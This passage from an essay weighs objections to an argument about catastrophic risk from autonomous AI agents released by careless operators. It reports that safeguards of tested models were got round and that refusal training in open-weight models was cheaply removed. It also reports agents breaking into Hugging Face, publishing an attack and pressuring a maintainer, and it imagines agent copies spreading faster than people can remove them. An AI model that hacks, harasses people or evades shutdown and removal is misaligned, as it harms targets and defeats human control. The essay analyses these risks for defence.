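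An enthusiast who wants to run everything at home may have to wait longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. Cost is a smaller obstacle. One of AISI's long hacking exercises cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was noticeably weaker, but at these prices many people could afford to let an agent keep trying.

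### Objections to the argument

The formula assumes that operators act independently, but most of them use the same few models. A provider that trains its model to refuse a dangerous task stops thousands of operators at once. Suppose this shared safeguard has a one-in-ten chance of being broken. If it is broken, each operator's chance of a reckless release (p) is one in 1,000, and if it works, p is zero. The average is still one in 10,000, but with 10,000 operators the chance of at least one reckless release falls from 63% to about 10%.

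This is a good objection to the 63%, but it doesn't reduce the expected number of releases, which is one a year in both cases. In the correlated version, nine years in ten have no reckless releases and the tenth has about ten. Defenders might cope with one dangerous agent and be overwhelmed by ten. The safeguard also has to be one that operators can't remove. AISI found that basic techniques can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusal training, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

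**Providers keep control of the strongest models.** CAISI, an American government body that evaluates AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A provider can monitor its customers, ban them and fix weaknesses as they appear. Its safeguards can also improve. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours to get round those of another model released six months later.

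However, AISI has found a way round the safeguards of every system it has tested. And the lag between closed and open-weight models only delays the problem, because the level of ability an agent needs to do serious harm doesn't rise when models improve. If a closed model reaches that level this year, an open-weight one will probably reach it next year. The delay helps only if people use it to improve their defences, and AISI describes it as a short window to prepare.

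**Defenders have the same models.** When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

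Both are partly right, depending on who is defending. A technology company can have a model working on its defences within hours, but a volunteer who maintains free software in the evenings may not even learn that an agent has targeted the project. Even when defenders have a fix, it can reach users too late. Epoch AI reported in October that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

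**Most of these stunts are partly for show.** ChaosGPT's operator was probably joking, and Ayrey picked Truth Terminal's best lines. If operators exaggerate how much freedom their agents have, the famous cases make p look larger than it is. People who treat a destructive goal as a joke may also stop once an agent could achieve it, so p might fall as agents improve.

That is plausible for jokers but not for careless people, who don't think they are doing anything dangerous. MJ Rathbun's operator thought they had released a bug-fixer. An operator like that will give a better model the same accounts and the same instruction not to ask, and will probably feel safer doing so because better models make fewer obvious mistakes. Theatre also does little to limit the harm from an agent that has real tools. AISI's agent put a real maintainer under pressure, though it may have believed some of the time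 that the whole exercise was fictional.

**A reckless release becomes a catastrophe only if four things happen.** The agent has to arrive at a harmful plan, carry it out, keep going after people notice, and do damage that nobody can repair. ChaosGPT never got past the planning. The agent in AISI's test had a plan, but a maintainer stopped it. MJ Rathbun published its attack, but the damage was limited and the agent eventually went quiet. If each of the four steps had a one-in-ten chance, q would be one in 10,000, and both of the larger percentages in the arithmetic would fall to nearly zero.

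This is the strongest objection to the argument as it applies to the agents of 2026. No public evidence shows that an enthusiast's agent could complete all four steps, and an operator, a provider or a server host can normally still end the run. But q depends on the models, and it could rise suddenly. A small improvement might let an agent's copies appear faster than anyone removes them, and what had been a nuisance would then spread much as Austin's rabbits did. At that point, one more person like the existing operators would be enough to start the spread.
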